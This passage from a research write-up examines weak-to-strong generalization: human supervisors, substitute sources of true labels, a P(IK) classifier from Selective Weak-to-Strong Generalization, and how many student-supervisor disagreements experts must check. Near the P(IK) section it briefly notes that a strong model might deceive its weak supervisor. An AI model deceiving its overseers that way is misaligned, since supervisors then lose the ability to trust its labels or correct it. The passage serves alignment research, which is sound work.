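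A more direct test uses people as supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models and checking whether the results are similar to those with small-model supervisors. For a fair comparison, the small model's labels would have to cover the same questions, match the children's accuracy for each answer class and level of difficulty, and be used to train the same student model. If the student copied more of the children's errors than the small model's, today's experiments would overstate how well models generalize from human supervision. Adults answering questions about popular misconceptions might be a harder test, since pretraining text probably contains far more adult misconceptions than children's mistakes.

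Both differences probably make current gains look larger than they would be with superhuman students, but they affect different assumptions. Leakage makes the true concept more available, while imitation saliency makes the supervisor's errors easier to learn. Methods that failed in current experiments may also deserve another test. Burns and colleagues note that regularization, which didn't help their students, could matter more when a student can fit the weak labels well.

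### Substitutes for true labels

Experimenters can look for tasks that are too hard for the supervisor but whose answers are available from another source. Each source covers only some kinds of question.

| Source of answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Experts who know more than the supervisor | Questions beyond the experts, and often those on which they disagree |
| Machine-checked proofs | Questions without a formal statement, and statements that nobody has proved or disproved |
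| Forecasts that later resolve | Questions with distant, vague or private outcomes |
| Planted concepts | Concepts too complex for the experimenter to specify |

Expert answers fit the standard experiment best because an expert can judge ordinary questions in the same form the supervisor saw. But experts publish their answers, so leakage is likely. Experts may also share some of the supervisor's mistakes, which the experiment would then count as correct.

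A proof checker can confirm a proof that no person could follow, so this source can extend beyond human ability. But the scored sample is biased toward statements that were easy to prove or disprove, because a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. Translating an ordinary question into formal language can also change its meaning.

Forecasts avoid leaked answers if all the training data predate the events, but each outcome is only weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, the supervisor always predicts 60% and the student always predicts 70%. The student's expected squared error is only 0.01 lower, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Detecting the improvement with 80% probability, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 660 independent questions. Many forecasts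 depend on the same elections or markets, so a real test would need more questions.

Planted concepts provide exact answers and let experimenters control leakage, but like the invented guilds, they are more regular than natural concepts. Because the four sources have different biases, a relation between probe accuracy and gain that holds for several of them is more likely to hold on tasks that nobody can check.

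Reference answers for very hard questions can also be wrong, and the questions can contain errors. Either fault can cause a student's correct answer to be marked wrong.

Checking only the questions where the student and the reference disagree would bias the corrections in the student's favour. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the questions where the two agree, and they should not know which answers came from the student.

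### Predicting whether the strong model knows the answer

Researchers could also use true labels on one task to train a classifier that estimates what a strong model knows about another task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does this with Qwen-14B. The model first answers ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. The researchers label each question by whether the model was right, then fine-tune the model to predict this label. The resulting classifier, called P(IK) for "probability that I know", needs no true labels when applied to new questions.

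During weak-to-strong training, the student uses its own answer as the label when P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise, it uses the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, this raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% on SciQ, from 80.9% to 83.4% on BoolQ and from 81.4% to 83.9% on CosmosQA, with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor.

Choosing labels well accounts for only part of this improvement. In one control, the student trained on the ARC data and the weak labels without using the classifier to select labels. It still achieved about three quarters of the improvement on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. The extra true labels from ARC may therefore have helped on their own, and a fair comparison would give them to the competing methods too.

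The paper tested how well the classifier separates questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, so 0.5 is chance.

| Test questions | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CosmosQA (reading with common sense) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
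| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The paper calls this transfer promising, which is reasonable for the first three datasets. But the classifier did worse on the two hardest ones, and no better than chance on arithmetic. Superhuman tasks would probably differ from the training questions in both subject and difficulty, as GSM8K does from ARC. To separate the effects of subject and difficulty, an experimenter could train the classifier on easy science questions and test it on hard ones, then repeat the test with equally difficult questions from other subjects.

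The method relies on a fixed cut-off of 0.8, so a good ranking is also not enough. If, on a new task, the model is right on only 60% of the questions above the cut-off and the supervisor is right on 75%, the method replaces the supervisor's labels with less accurate ones. The paper also acknowledges that a strong model might deceive its weak supervisor and make the classifier unreliable.

### How many disagreements experts have to check

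Experts who can check only a few answers should check a random sample of the questions on which the student and its weak supervisor disagree, as in the procedure for measuring misfit. Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of yes/no questions, and let $p$ be the share of those disagreements on which the student is right. The student is then no more accurate than the supervisor if $p = 0.5$, and 4 percentage points more accurate if $p = 0.6$.

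For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting $p = 0.6$, the required number of checked disagreements is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

Finding 194 disagreements takes about 970 questions, but the experts only have to judge those 194. With 50 checked disagreements, the test would detect the gain only about a quarter of the time. If $p$ were 0.7, about 47 checked disagreements would be enough. Drawing a separate conclusion for each class requires the full number of checked disagreements in each class.

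These figures depend on the experts always being right. Suppose the student is right in 60% of its disagreements with the supervisor, but the experts wrongly side with the supervisor in 10% of all disagreements. The student's measured share is then 50%, and checking more cases will not reveal its gain over the supervisor.

The calculation also assumes that the experts can settle every case in the random sample. Suppose they can settle only 40% of the disagreements, and the student wins 70% of those, or 28% of all disagreements. The student's overall share could then be anywhere from 28%, if it won none of the unsettled cases, to 88%, if it won all of them. At the same success rate, experts would have to settle more than 71% of disagreements for the settled cases alone to guarantee a gain.

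The student may well do worse on the cases that experts can't settle, because those are probably harder and their answers are less likely to be in the pretraining data. To test this, the experts should record how long each case takes them. If $p$ falls as checking time increases, the student's performance on the settled cases probably overstates its performance on the rest. Model-generated difficulty ratings are a weaker guide. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare questions by difficulty, its ratings matched human ones better on mathematics than on some language tasks, where it tended to rate longer questions as harder.

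An experimenter can test the extrapolation on a dataset with known answers by hiding the true labels for the quarter of the questions that experts took longest to check. They estimate $p$ from the other three quarters, including any trend with checking time, and predict its value in the hidden quarter before looking at the labels. If the prediction fails, the same extrapolation deserves little trust on questions that no expert can answer.
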